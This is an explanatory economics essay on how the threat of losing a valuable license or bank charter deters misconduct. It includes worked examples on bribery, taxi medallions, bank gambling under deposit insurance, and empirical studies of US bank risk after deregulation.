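# Charter Value and Revocable Licenses as Incentives for Good Conduct

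## How a license that can be lost discourages misconduct

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that is illegal without one. A license can be worth a lot of money because it keeps competitors out, so an authority that can revoke it can influence how the holder behaves. Economists have used this idea to explain the conduct of banks, doctors and taxi drivers.

Many large American cities have issued a limited number of taxi medallions, the permits required to run a taxi, and have let the owners sell them. As Svorny (1997) explains in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, the limit raises profits, so medallions become very valuable. Where the city also regulates fares, drivers have a reason to refuse passengers bound for places where a return fare is unlikely, even though the law requires them to accept everyone. Refusing a passenger saves a driver a little time and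 fuel, but a driver whose medallion the city revokes loses all the profit it would have brought in later years. Gallick and Sisk argued in 1987, in work that Svorny discusses, that the prospect of this loss discourages drivers from turning passengers away.

The medallion owner's extra profit is a *rent*, or earnings above what is needed to keep a person or firm in the activity. The *license value*, V, is the present value of the profit a holder expects from keeping its license, beyond what it could earn without it. For a bank, whose license is its charter, this is called charter value or, in much of the literature, franchise value. *Revocation* is the permanent withdrawal of a license by the authority that granted it, whereas a suspension is temporary. A revocable license works as a *hostage*, meaning something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its side of a bargain.

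A rent in this sense need not make anyone rich over a lifetime. In Svorny's example, accountants in California had to work for two years at very low pay before they could qualify, and later earnings above the market wage made up for it. Over a whole career they might earn no more than people of similar skill elsewhere. But after those two years they can recover their investment only by continuing to practice, so losing the license would still cost them a lot. A doctor stands to lose both the return on years of training and any extra profit that comes from limits on the number of doctors.

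### Where the idea comes from

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. The modern version of this idea starts with *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), in which Becker and Stigler asked how a government could keep police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. They proposed letting enforcers share in the compensation that victims claim. Their more influential proposal was to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss those who took bribes.

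How much more depends on the chance of detection. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the calculation in its simplest form. An official earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. A bribe is worth b. With probability p the government detects the bribe, and the official falls back to v with nothing to show for it; otherwise the official keeps both wage and bribe. Honesty pays as long as

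w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

If an official is offered a $10,000 bribe and has an even chance of being caught, the job must pay $10,000 more than the official could earn elsewhere for the threat of losing it to deter the official from accepting. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the job must pay $90,000 more.

Such premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested that the government recover the money by charging an entry fee for the job equal to the premium. The official would then earn only the market wage overall but would still have a great deal to lose. In theory, the government could then cut almost all its spending on audits, because a large enough premium makes up for any small chance of detection. But Olken points out that a government that collects a high fee from each new recruit has a reason to fire existing officials without cause.

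The word "hostage" came into this literature from the study of bargaining. In 1960, Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can solve the problem by confessing to a shameful act, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to commerce. He distinguished threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from commitments, which parties make to protect an exchange that benefits both.

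Raub (2009) states the argument mathematically in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. One party must decide whether to trust another, who would profit from abusing that trust. If the second party first puts up a hostage worth more to it than that profit, it has no reason to cheat, and the first party can safely deal with it. Both end up better off than if they had not dealt, which is why a party may offer a hostage voluntarily.

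### The condition for compliance

The holder of a license loses it only if the authority discovers misconduct and acts on it, and the holder receives the license's value year by year.

Suppose that a license brings its holder a rent r each year and that the holder values a dollar next year at d dollars today, where d is less than one. By cheating once, the holder can gain g. With probability p the authority responds by revoking the license from next year on. The rents that lie ahead are worth

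V = dr + d²r + d³r + … = dr/(1 − d).

An honest holder has this year's rent plus V. A holder who cheats has this year's rent plus g, and then keeps V only with probability 1 − p. Honesty is at least as good when r + V ≥ r + g + (1 − p)V, which simplifies to

g ≤ pV.

If the rent is $10 million a year, d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, then V is $9 million divided by 0.1, or $90 million, and the license deters misconduct that gains the holder up to $45 million. The limit is the same for a holder who plans to cheat every year until the authority revokes the license. At a yearly gain of $45 million, that plan and always being honest are both worth $100 million.

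| Change to the example | License value V | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = $10 million, d = 0.9, p = 0.5) | $90 million | $45 million |
| Rent falls to $5 million | $45 million | $22.5 million |
| d rises to 0.95 | $190 million | $95 million |
| d falls to 0.8 | $40 million | $20 million |
| p rises to 0.9 | $90 million | $81 million |
| p falls to 0.1 | $90 million | $9 million |

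The result is very sensitive to d. A holder in financial trouble, such as a bank close to failure, needs money now and may not be around to collect later rents, so it places a low value on the future and has little to lose from losing the license.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, derived a closely related condition for markets with no licensing authority. In their model, a firm that promises high quality can secretly deliver low quality, but every customer learns of the deception by the next period and buys elsewhere. A firm that earns only the competitive price still always cheats, because the future sales it would lose bring in nothing above their cost. The threat of losing customers deters a firm only to the extent that their business is profitable.

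Their analysis also shows that g may grow along with r, which the simple condition hides. A higher price makes honest sales more profitable, but it also raises the profit on every shoddy item sold at that price. Klein and Leffler found that the incentive to be honest is normally stronger. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough price secures honesty as long as a cheating firm would not expand its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise produce. A license that lets its holder grow very quickly for a short time could fail to meet this requirement.

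### How the threat weakens

V is $90 million only if the rents go on forever. If ten more years of rent remain after the current one, V is about $59 million and the license deters gains up to $29 million. With three years left, it deters gains up to $12 million, and in the last year it deters none.

In Klein and Leffler's model, a known end date removes from the start the firm's incentive to maintain quality. Customers expect cheating in the last period and refuse to pay extra for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A license is less exposed to this problem because its rent comes at least partly from the legal limit on competitors and does not depend wholly on what customers expect, so the danger is concentrated in the closing years. An uncertain end also weakens the incentive, but does so evenly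 over time. If each year brings a one-in-ten chance that a new law or technology will make the license worthless, the holder in effect discounts by 0.81 instead of 0.9, and V falls to about $43 million.

V can be high because the holder expects to profit from future misconduct. Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in a 2008 paper that Olken summarizes, studied officials in an Indian employment program who put invented workers on the payroll. When theft from one type of project became more profitable, theft from the other type declined, apparently because the officials did not want to lose a job that now let them steal more. This is good evidence that people weigh future gains against present ones.

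Re-entry, the return to the same activity after losing a license, weakens the deterrent effect of revocation. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the industry under a new name. Suppose instead that the holder in the example can come back after two years, through a new company or in another place, and earn the same rent as before. Revocation then costs the holder only two years of rent, worth $17.1 million today, just as a two-year suspension would. The threat of losing the license therefore deters gains up to about $8.6 million instead of $45 million.

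A holder may also avoid the loss by selling the license before the authority acts. When owners can trade a license, Svorny notes, its price comes to equal the present value of the profits that buyers expect from it. An owner who cheats and then sells in time for $90 million therefore loses nothing. If the chance of selling in time is 80 percent, the largest gain that the license deters drops from $45 million to $9 million. The new owner still has a strong reason to behave, because a buyer who paid $90 million earns only a normal return and would lose the whole sum if the license were revoked. The incentive is therefore weakest in the seller's last months, and an authority can strengthen it by investigating before it approves a transfer.

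Another problem is that only the holder knows what the license is worth to it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son hostage, then found that the father valued the boy less than the king had supposed. An authority that estimates the license's value, V, from past profits can make the same mistake with a firm that is already planning to leave the business.

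### Why not rely on fines or bonds

An authority can set a fine at any level, but it cannot collect more than the wrongdoer has. Svorny's case for licensing doctors rests on the fact that people can escape civil and criminal fines by moving their assets or going bankrupt, so the largest penalty available may be too small. If the authority can reach only $20 million of the holder's other assets, a fine imposed with probability 0.5 deters gains up to $10 million. The threat of losing the license deters gains up to $45 million, and the holder cannot hide the license or move it abroad. Using both penalties raises the limit to $55 million.

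Taking back the proceeds also helps deter misconduct. In the basic condition, the license holder keeps g even if caught, unlike the bribed official in Becker and Stigler's problem, who loses the bribe on detection. If the authority can both revoke the license and recover the gain, the condition becomes g ≤ pV/(1 − p), and the limit in the example doubles to $90 million.

A posted bond, which is money paid in beforehand and forfeited for misconduct, avoids the problem of collecting a penalty afterward. But applicants must find the money first, which keeps out honest ones without capital. Svorny, drawing on Shapiro and Stiglitz, notes a second problem, that whoever holds the bond may be tempted to find a pretext for keeping it. Raub, following Williamson, distinguishes a hostage's value to the party that gives it from its value to the party that receives it. A license can be worth $90 million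 to its holder and nothing to the authority that revokes it, which removes the temptation. But if the authority can auction the vacant license to someone else, it faces the same temptation as a government that sells jobs.

Customers pay extra for the advantage, an amount Klein and Leffler call "protection money". Where a license creates the rent by restricting entry, some customers also go without the service or turn to unlicensed suppliers. In 1997, Svorny found that no empirical study had tried to calculate whether licensing produced a net gain.

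### What has to happen before a holder loses the license

The probability p differs from the chance of an inspection, though the two are easy to confuse. Olken's experiment on village road projects in Indonesia shows the difference. He raised the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty in some villages and measured how much of the reported spending had gone missing, using core samples of the roads and surveys of local prices and wages. Missing spending fell substantially, from roughly 28 percent to 19 percent, but remained far from zero even when an audit was certain.

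The auditors do not seem to have been corrupt, since their scores matched those of independent engineers reasonably well. They reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which would not have supported a criminal case. People also adjusted to what the auditors examined. The auditors did not check who was hired, and in audited villages relatives of local officials and project heads became more likely to get paid work on the roads.

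So p is the product of the probabilities of detection, proof and revocation. If an authority notices 80 percent of violations, can prove half of those it notices and revokes the license in a quarter of the cases it proves, p is 0.1. The license in the example then deters only violations that would gain less than $9 million.

Because p multiplies V, a valuable position should do little to keep its holder honest when nobody is watching. A study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) gives this some support. The city began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in September 1996, and the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6 percent over the first nine months. Prices rose again by about five percentage points when monitoring eased. Across the whole period, including the months before the crackdown, there was no clear link between purchasing officers'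 pay and the prices they got. But in the later phase, when monitoring was looser but had not stopped, prices were further below their pre-crackdown level where officers were better paid. During the most intense monitoring, any such difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Rasmusen (1992) proposed that well-paid employees steal less simply because they want extra money less, in which case the threat of dismissal would not matter. If that were the main reason in Buenos Aires, there would be no obvious reason for pay to matter more in the later phase of the crackdown than before it, as it did. One study of one city's hospitals cannot settle the question. *Corruption and Government Salaries* (2025) describes conflicting results in the wider literature on official pay, with theory and experiments mostly favorable to the idea that high salaries reduce corruption.

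How well an actual license deters misconduct depends partly on where the rent comes from and whether it will last. Svorny argues, for example, that certification, which lets uncertified competitors go on trading, would create no lasting extra profit to forfeit. Deterrence also depends on whether the authority would see the misconduct, could prove it, and would then revoke the license. In Raub's model, a party that abuses trust automatically loses its hostage. A real authority has to decide whether to revoke, and when the holder is a large firm, its customers and employees may lose almost as much as its owners.

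## Why a bank with a valuable charter avoids gambling

The authorities can take away a bank's charter without proving that its owners broke a rule. When the bank can no longer repay its depositors, they can close it or hand it to new owners. Owners who expect this have a reason to avoid insolvency, but they may also have strong reasons to risk it.

### Why insured banks are tempted to gamble

Bank shareholders have *limited liability*, so they can lose the money they put in but owe nothing more if the bank fails. They collect the profit when a risky loan pays off, while depositors, or whoever insures the deposits, bear much of the loss when it does not. This creates *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss.

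Suppose a bank with no money of its own takes $100 in deposits and must repay $102 at the end of the year. It can make safe loans, which return $106, or risky loans, which return $112 with probability 0.85 and otherwise nothing. The risky loans are a bad investment because they return only $95.20 on average. But the owners earn $4 from the safe loans and an average of $8.50 from the risky loans, which give them an 85 percent chance of earning $10. Choosing the risky loans is *gambling*, which means choosing assets with a lower expected return but a higher payoff to the owners if they succeed. On average, gambling earns the owners an extra $4.50 and costs whoever repays the depositors $15.30. The economy loses the difference, $10.80, because the bank made the worse loans.

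Uninsured depositors who could see the bank's loans would prevent this gambling. To expect $102 from a gambling bank, they would demand a promise of $120, which is more than the risky loans return even when they succeed. Insured depositors have no reason to check the loans, since they receive $102 either way. If the insurer also charges every bank the same premium, a bank pays nothing extra for gambling. In *Imperfect Competition, Risk Taking, and Regulation in Banking*, Matutes and Vives (2000) found that intense competition makes this worse, because banks with flat-rate insurance bid too much for deposits. In their model, premiums that rise with risk lead to lower deposit rates and fewer failures, but the insurer can charge them only if it can measure the risk.

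Abolishing deposit insurance would not necessarily stop banks from gambling. Depositors cannot easily judge a bank's loans, and each has little reason to pay for an investigation that would benefit all the others. They may also expect the government to rescue them. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) notes that countries without formal deposit insurance have had banking crises too, and reports that its results hold without such insurance.

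### Where charter value comes from

Charter value gives the owners something to lose beyond the money they have invested. Much of this value has come from rules that limit competition. When a government issues few charters and restricts where banks can open branches, existing banks can charge more for loans and pay less for deposits. Ceilings on deposit rates, which the United States introduced in the 1930s, stopped banks from outbidding each other for savers. If a ceiling lets the bank in the example pay back $102 on each $100 of deposits when competition would have forced it to pay $105, the ceiling saves it $3 a year.

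A bank can also create charter value by running its business well. Li, Ritchken and colleagues (1993), in *Regulatory Taxes, Investment, and Financing Decisions for Insured Banks*, point out that a bank skilled at judging borrowers can expect to keep finding profitable loans. It can serve long-standing customers cheaply because it already knows them, and a good reputation lowers the cost of raising money. New competitors may take years to build the same advantages, so deregulation probably threatens this part of charter value less.

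Underpriced deposit insurance is another source of charter value. Thomson (1987), in *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares*, studied 43 American savings and loan associations, which are banks that specialize in mortgages. He estimated how much of their stock-market value came from their charters rather than from the assets and debts on their books. The estimates ranged from 10 to 35 percent between early 1984 and mid-1986, but in half of the quarters they were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Thomson concluded that government guarantees accounted for a substantial part of the charter value. Beverly Hills Savings and Loan had debts that exceeded its assets by $58 million on its own books at the end of March 1985, about a month before the authorities took it over. Investors still valued its shares at $19 million, because the shareholders would profit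 if it recovered and someone else would pay if it did not.

A bank that fails loses this subsidy along with the rest of its charter value. However, the subsidy is worth most to a bank that plans to go on gambling, so it gives the owners a reason to keep the bank open but little reason to run it safely.

### When the charter outweighs the gamble

In *Deregulation and Bank Financial Policy*, Marcus (1984) argued that economists had ignored the value of a bank's charter when they assumed that an insured bank would do best by taking as much risk as it could. In his model, as Li and colleagues describe it, the charter is worth a fixed fraction of deposits if the bank's assets cover its deposits at the next audit, and nothing if they fall short. If the charter is worth $36, the bank's owners have $37 when assets exceed deposits by $1 at the audit, but nothing when assets are $1 short.

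Owners lose the value of the charter if their bank becomes insolvent, which can make them extremely cautious. But deposit insurance is worth more to them the more risk the bank takes, which can lead them to take extreme risks instead. Marcus found that owners are more likely to choose high risk as charter value falls. He warned that deregulation, by making it easier for new banks to enter, could lead to more insolvencies unless the government offset the effect.

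Marcus took the value of the charter as given, but in the model of Hellmann and colleagues it depends on how hard banks compete. Each year a bank sets its deposit rate, takes in deposits, and invests them either prudently or in a gamble. The regulator cannot see which investment the bank chose, but at the end of the year it inspects the bank's accounts and revokes the charter if the bank cannot repay its depositors in full.

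Let prudence earn the bank m_P a year and gambling earn it m_G on average, and let s be the probability that the gamble succeeds. The charter value of a prudent bank is V = d·m_P/(1 − d), where d is again the value today of a dollar next year. By the general condition for compliance, g ≤ pV, the bank stays prudent as long as

m_G − m_P ≤ (1 − s)V.

Here the gain from misconduct, g, is the extra profit from gambling, and the probability of revocation, p, is the probability that the gamble fails. Because insolvency triggers revocation, the regulator does not have to detect the gamble or prove that it was improper. However, a bank whose gamble succeeds keeps both the profit and the charter. The condition also leaves out the size of the insurer's loss. A gamble with a 1 percent chance of failure carries an expected charter loss of only 1 percent of V, even if a failure would be extremely expensive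 for the public.

With d = 0.9, the bank in the example has a charter worth $36 when it repays $102 for every $100 of deposits. Gambling would gain the bank $4.50 but carry a 15 percent chance of losing the $36 charter. The expected loss of $5.40 exceeds the gain, so the bank makes the safe loans. This comparison changes as competition raises the cost of deposits.

| Repaid per $100 of deposits | Yearly profit from safe loans (m_P) | Charter value (V) | Gain from gambling (m_G − m_P) | Expected loss of charter value ((1 − s)V) | Better choice for owners |
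|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $102.00 | $4.00 | $36.00 | $4.50 | $5.40 | Safe loans |
| $102.60 | $3.40 | $30.60 | $4.59 | $4.59 | Either |
| $104.00 | $2.00 | $18.00 | $4.80 | $2.70 | Gambling |
| $105.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 | $4.95 | $1.35 | Gambling |

The gain from gambling is nearly the same in the first row and the last. The bank's decision changes because its charter value falls. A $3 increase in the yearly cost of deposits eliminates three-quarters of the profit the bank expects in every future year. A more patient bank could withstand more competition, but at $105 it would stay prudent only if d were above about 0.97.

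Hellmann and colleagues concluded that financial liberalization can undermine prudent banking, a prediction that Michael Keeley tested on American banks in 1990. The prediction depends on banks competing by raising deposit rates. In some models where banks also compete for borrowers, competition makes them safer.

### Why a bank close to failure gambles

*Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model of Bank Behavior* (Suarez, 1994) models a bank that can choose any level of risk up to a legal limit. The bank has a local monopoly on deposits, and its risky assets return as much on average as its safe ones. If the bank's value to its owners is above a critical level, it takes no risk at all. Below that level, it takes as much risk and holds as little capital as the rules allow. Moderate risk is never best, because it endangers the charter without getting the full benefit of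 limited liability.

Stronger competition, looser rules and higher interest rates all reduce the present value of a bank's future profits. They can bring the bank closer to gambling without visibly changing its behavior, until one more small change makes it switch. The bank's market value may even rise when it switches. If a regulator relaxes the limit on risk, for example, the owners switch only if gambling is worth more to them than staying safe. A rising share price may therefore be a misleading sign of safety. If competition is perfect, the bank expects no profit above its costs, so the threat of closure has no effect on it.

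In Suarez's basic model, losses too small to close a bank do not weaken it in the next period. Real banks can carry such losses for years. Suppose the bank in the example owes $102 at the end of the year, but earlier losses have left it with only $95 to lend. Safe loans would return $100.70, leaving the bank $1.30 short and certain to lose its charter. Risky loans would return $106.40 with probability 0.85, enough to repay the depositors, leave the owners $4.40 and save a charter worth $36. Gambling is therefore worth $34.34 to the owners, who would get nothing from safe lending. A more valuable charter would make gambling more attractive, since risky loans are now the only way to keep it.

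Bankers and economists call this gambling on resurrection. Hellmann and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the regulator sees every insolvency and closes the bank at once. American authorities were often much slower in the 1980s, as the case of Beverly Hills Savings suggests.

The owners might prefer to cover the $1.30 themselves. They would then have $34.70, slightly more than the gamble is worth, and the regulator would avoid a costly failure. But Suarez shows that a right to rescue the bank can encourage healthy banks to take risks. Without this right, even a $1 shortfall would cost the owners the whole charter. The right lets them keep the charter by covering a small shortfall, and they can still walk away from a large one. As long as the interest rate is higher than his measure of the bank's market power, a bank with this right always takes the maximum risk, however strict the capital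 rules.

This result depends partly on Suarez's assumption that risky assets return as much on average as safe ones. In the numerical example, a healthy bank that gambles and fails is $102 short, far more than the charter is worth, so its owners would abandon it and the right to rescue it would make no difference. He also argues that banks too big for the authorities to close face no threat of losing their charters, so their large profits don't discourage them from taking risks.

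Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?*, tried to measure how close to failure a bank must be before its shareholders benefit from more risk. They describe limited liability as a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect sell the bank's assets to its creditors for the amount the bank owes, however little the assets are worth. In a safe bank, this right is worth little because shareholders are unlikely to use it, and extra risk mainly endangers the charter. As the bank weakens, shareholders become more likely to use the right and would save more by doing so, until the benefit of extra risk outweighs the expected loss of the charter.

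To find the turning point, Park and Peristiani used the market-to-book ratio, or q, the market value of a bank's assets divided by their book value. A bank with a valuable charter has a high q because the charter does not appear on its books, but q also includes the value of the put option. They used about 1,200 bank failures between 1985 and 1992 to estimate from each bank's accounts its chance of failing in a given year. They then compared that chance with q for 337 publicly traded bank holding companies from 1986 to 1992.

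They found that q fell as the chance of failure rose, up to a threshold of about 17 percent a year. Above that threshold, q rose with the chance of failure. Only about 3 percent of the observations were above the threshold, and the median chance of failure was less than 1 percent. The threshold was lower for banks with fewer core deposits, the stable balances that loyal customers keep, which fits the idea that these banks had less valuable charters to protect. Park and Peristiani concluded that most shareholders shared regulators' interest in safety, even during a period of serious banking trouble.

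The evidence for the upper part of the curve is limited because few banks were that risky and only three of the holding companies failed, although leaving out any single observation did not change the pattern. With quarterly data, the turning point was about 11 percent. The lower part could also arise because a badly run bank is likely to be both riskier and less valuable, whatever investors think of risk. If the estimate is roughly right, regulators should close a failing bank well before it reaches the turning point. This is close to the aim of the 1991 American law that requires regulators to act early against weak banks.

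### Capital requirements and deposit-rate ceilings

Regulators usually try to prevent gambling by making owners invest more of their own money. Hellmann and colleagues show that this has two opposite effects. Owners with more capital in the bank lose more if a gamble fails, which makes gambling less attractive. But they could earn more on that capital elsewhere, so the requirement reduces the bank's yearly profit and therefore its charter value, which makes gambling more attractive.

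Suppose the owners in the example must add $8 of their own money for every $100 of deposits, and could have earned 10 percent on it elsewhere. When the bank repays $102, the gain from gambling falls from $4.50 to $3.64, and the expected loss of charter value falls from $5.40 to $4.97. Because the gain falls by more than the loss, the bank has less reason to gamble than before. If it repays $105, though, no amount of capital is enough by itself. With $25 of capital, the safe loans earn nothing beyond what the capital costs, so the charter is worthless, while gambling still gains the owners $2.25. A capital requirement would work here only if it also made banks offer less for deposits, which is how Hellmann and colleagues argue such requirements become effective.

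The harm to charter value matters more to owners who care more about future profits. In the example, if d were 0.96 instead of 0.9, every extra dollar of required capital would make gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues add that when all banks must raise capital at once, its price goes up, which reduces charter values further. Li and colleagues found that capital rules can also backfire when interest rates are uncertain. The safest portfolio may then be a mixture of loans and bonds that does not meet the capital requirement, and a bank forced to give it up may choose a riskier one.

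If capital requirements work partly by lowering deposit rates, a regulator could limit the rates directly. Hellmann and colleagues favor combining the two policies, because a bank that intends to gamble expects to earn more on each deposit than a prudent bank does, and so has more reason to attract deposits with high rates.

In the example, suppose again that the bank has no capital of its own and its competitors all repay $102. Suppose also that each extra dollar it offers raises its deposits by 25 percent of their original size. A prudent bank would gain nothing by offering more, because at $103 it would earn $3 per $100 on a deposit base one-quarter larger, or $3.75 in total instead of $4. A bank that plans to gamble for a year does best by offering $105 and growing by 75 percent. Its expected profit is then $10.41, which is $6.41 more than it would earn from prudence. That gain exceeds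 the $5.40 of charter value it puts at risk, so a charter valuable enough to prevent gambling at a fixed size is not enough when the bank can grow. Klein and Leffler's warning about firms that can expand quickly while cheating applies here too.

A ceiling of $102.50 would solve the problem by reducing the gain from gambling to $5.08, less than the expected loss of charter value. It would not affect prudent banks, which pay only $102. Hellmann and colleagues also suggest limiting how fast banks can grow, although this would hold back banks that grow because they are well run.

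Limiting the number of banks would also raise charter values, but each remaining bank could still offer excessive interest rates to attract deposits. If entry is too easy, new banks will compete away the profits that give a charter its value. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the government could charge a license fee that raises the total cost of entry to the charter value needed to keep banks prudent. Unlike Becker and Stigler's entry fee for officials, this fee protects existing banks' profits by keeping others out.

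In the basic model, combining a deposit-rate ceiling with a lower capital requirement can always give depositors the same return as a capital requirement alone while leaving banks with more profit. Hellmann and colleagues qualify this result when loan rates can respond, since banks with less capital may lend less and borrowers may then be worse off.

Deposit-rate ceilings also worked less well in the United States than the basic model suggests. Banks that could not offer higher rates competed by advertising, opening more branches and giving away toasters, which used up part of the profit the ceilings were supposed to protect. The ceilings were fixed in dollar terms, and after the oil shock of 1973 they were below inflation, so savers who left their money in the bank lost purchasing power, and many moved it elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues propose avoiding this by setting the ceiling at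 a fixed margin above the yield on government debt, high enough that it would normally restrain only banks that want to gamble. By 1983, American banks and savings associations were free to compete on deposit rates.

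## Bank risk after deregulation lowered charter values

Besides ceilings on deposit rates, limits on where banks could expand made American bank charters valuable. Before 1970, about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their own borders, so a poorly run bank could often survive even if a much better one operated in the next town. A federal law of 1956 also stopped bank holding companies, which own one or more banks, from buying a bank in another state unless that state had expressly allowed it, and no state had.

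*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes how this protection disappeared. Between 1975 and 1992, two-thirds of the states relaxed their limits on branching. During the 1980s and early 1990s, every state except Hawaii joined an arrangement that let holding companies own banks in more than one state, and in 1994 Congress permitted interstate banking nationwide. Cash machines, which arrived in the 1970s, also increased competition by letting a bank serve customers in a town where it had no full branch. From the late 1970s, money market mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in short-term debt, offered a close substitute for bank deposits. The end of the rate ceilings helped banks compete with these funds, but it also made them compete more with each other.

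Almost 100 American banks failed a year on average in the 1980s, the highest rate in fifty years. Flat-rate deposit insurance cannot explain this by itself, because it had rewarded risk-taking for most of those fifty years without causing major problems. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had made banks less cautious by reducing the value of their charters.

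### How economists measure charter value

Like Park and Peristiani, Keeley used the market-to-book ratio, q, to measure charter value. Demsetz and colleagues, who did the same, calculate it as

q = (E + L)/(A − goodwill),

where E is the market value of the bank's shares, L is the book value of its debts, including deposits, and A is the book value of its assets. Goodwill is the amount by which the price a bank paid for another business exceeded that business's book value. They subtract it because it is part of the buyer's charter value and would otherwise count as an ordinary asset.

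In their example, a bank's assets have a market value of $520 million and would cost $500 million to replace. The bank's charter is therefore worth $20 million, or 4 percent of its assets, and q is 1.04. A bank with $1 billion of assets and a charter also worth $20 million would have a q of only 1.02. Dividing by assets makes banks of very different sizes comparable.

However, q also includes the value to shareholders of the government's deposit guarantee, and Gan (2004) warns in *Banking market structure and financial stability* that this distorts q as a measure of charter value. Suppose competition cuts the value of the charter in the example from $20 million to $10 million, and the bank responds by gambling, which makes the guarantee worth $6 million to shareholders. The market value of the bank's assets falls only from $520 million to $516 million, and q from 1.04 to about 1.03, although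 the charter has lost half its value.

Bad loans cause the opposite error. If investors realize that the bank's loans are worth $10 million less than its books show, q falls from 1.04 to 1.02 even if the charter's value hasn't changed. The bank would then appear to have taken risks because its charter was worth little, when its risky loans were what lowered q.

### Keeley's explanation of the 1980s

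Keeley had to show that competition reduced charter values and that banks with less valuable charters took more risk. His earlier working paper, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), describes his sample of 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

Keeley tested the effect of competition by relating q to changes in state law. States relaxed their restrictions in different years, so he could compare banks that had lost some of their protection with banks that still had it. A recession or a rise in interest rates would affect both groups, so it should not be mistaken for the effect of the law. The results supported the idea that looser restrictions lowered charter values. But Demsetz and colleagues report that Keeley also found charter values had been falling since the 1950s. Most states did not begin to relax their branching rules until the mid-1970s,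 so these changes can account for only part of the decline.

Keeley then compared each bank's q with its capital and with the interest rate it paid on large certificates of deposit, which customers agree to leave in the bank for a fixed period. Deposit insurance covers each customer only up to a limit, so buyers of very large certificates demand more interest from a bank that looks unsafe. Banks with a higher q held more capital relative to their assets and paid lower rates on these certificates, as we would expect if valuable charters made banks more cautious.

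The connection with capital is partly automatic if capital is measured at market prices. Suppose the bank in the example has debts of $470 million and shares worth $50 million. Its capital is 9.6 percent of the market value of its assets. If its charter became worthless overnight, that figure would drop to 6 percent, even if the owners had not withdrawn any money or made any new loans. Interest rates on certificates avoid this problem because they reflect what depositors think of the bank. But if depositors and shareholders both discover that a bank has made bad loans, the bank will have a low q and pay high rates whether or not the value of its charter influenced its lending.

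Keeley's explanation fits the timing well, since charter values fell before failures rose, but it is less certain that the fall caused the failures. The changes in state law are the best evidence for the effect of competition on charter values, because one bank's bad loans are unlikely to have caused a state to change its law. They are weaker evidence for the effect of lower charter values on risk, because a law that lets competitors into a bank's market usually also lets the bank expand into other markets.

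### Whether banks with more to lose were safer

Demsetz and colleagues extended Keeley's work to 1986 through 1994. Their 938 yearly observations covered more than 100 publicly traded bank holding companies, which together held a little less than half of all American banking assets. They calculated each company's q at the start of a year, then measured how much its weekly stock returns varied during that year. Large swings suggest that investors keep changing their minds about the bank's future profits, so the measure captures risks from its loans, debts and derivatives, as well as the added risk of having little capital.

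The average q was 1.02, and the average bank's capital was about 6 percent of its assets, so charter value added about a third to what a typical bank's owners could lose if it failed.

Among companies of similar size in similar economic conditions, each additional percentage point of charter value was associated with about 3.6 percent less volatility. For a company with average volatility, that is the difference between 33 percent and about 31.8 percent. Demsetz and colleagues calculated that a company whose charter was worth 5 percent of its assets would be about 18 percent less volatile than a similar one whose charter was worth nothing. When they looked only at changes within each company over time, the estimate fell to 2.9 percent per percentage point. Lasting differences between companies, such as a cautious tradition at one of them, therefore cannot explain most of the pattern.

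Banks with valuable charters held more capital, but not much more. An extra five percentage points of charter value would raise a capital ratio of 6 percent to only about 6.4 percent. When Demsetz and colleagues compared banks with equal capital ratios, the link between charter value and volatility was still about four-fifths as strong, so most of the difference in risk must have come from something other than capital. They found that banks with more valuable charters spread their loans more evenly among real estate, consumer, business and other lending. However, these banks did not lend a smaller share of their assets or move away from business loans, which are relatively risky. This may be because good relationships with borrowers are a source of charter value, so the banks with the most to lose often lend a lot.

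Demsetz and colleagues found that a valuable charter was associated with about the same reduction in risks that affect all banks at once, such as a rise in interest rates, as in risks particular to one bank. Owners might be expected to care less about the shared risks, because the government is more likely to rescue a bank when many others are also in trouble.

The main weakness of these results is that q and volatility both depend on the share price. Gan notes that share prices tend to become more volatile after they fall. A fall also lowers q, so low q could accompany high volatility even if the bank never changed its behavior. Measuring q at the start of the year reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a bank's shares can stay volatile the year after they fall. The finding about diversified lending is more convincing in this respect, since it comes from the banks' accounts.

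It is also unclear how much of these banks' charter value came from protection from competitors. Demsetz and colleagues thought that efficiency and customer relationships had become more important sources by then. Good management could explain both the value and the safety, as it could in Park and Peristiani's results. *Bank Risk Taking*, a more recent working paper, looks more directly at market power. It reports that American banks with more power in their deposit markets make safer loans and rely less on borrowed money, although these banks may differ in other ways too.

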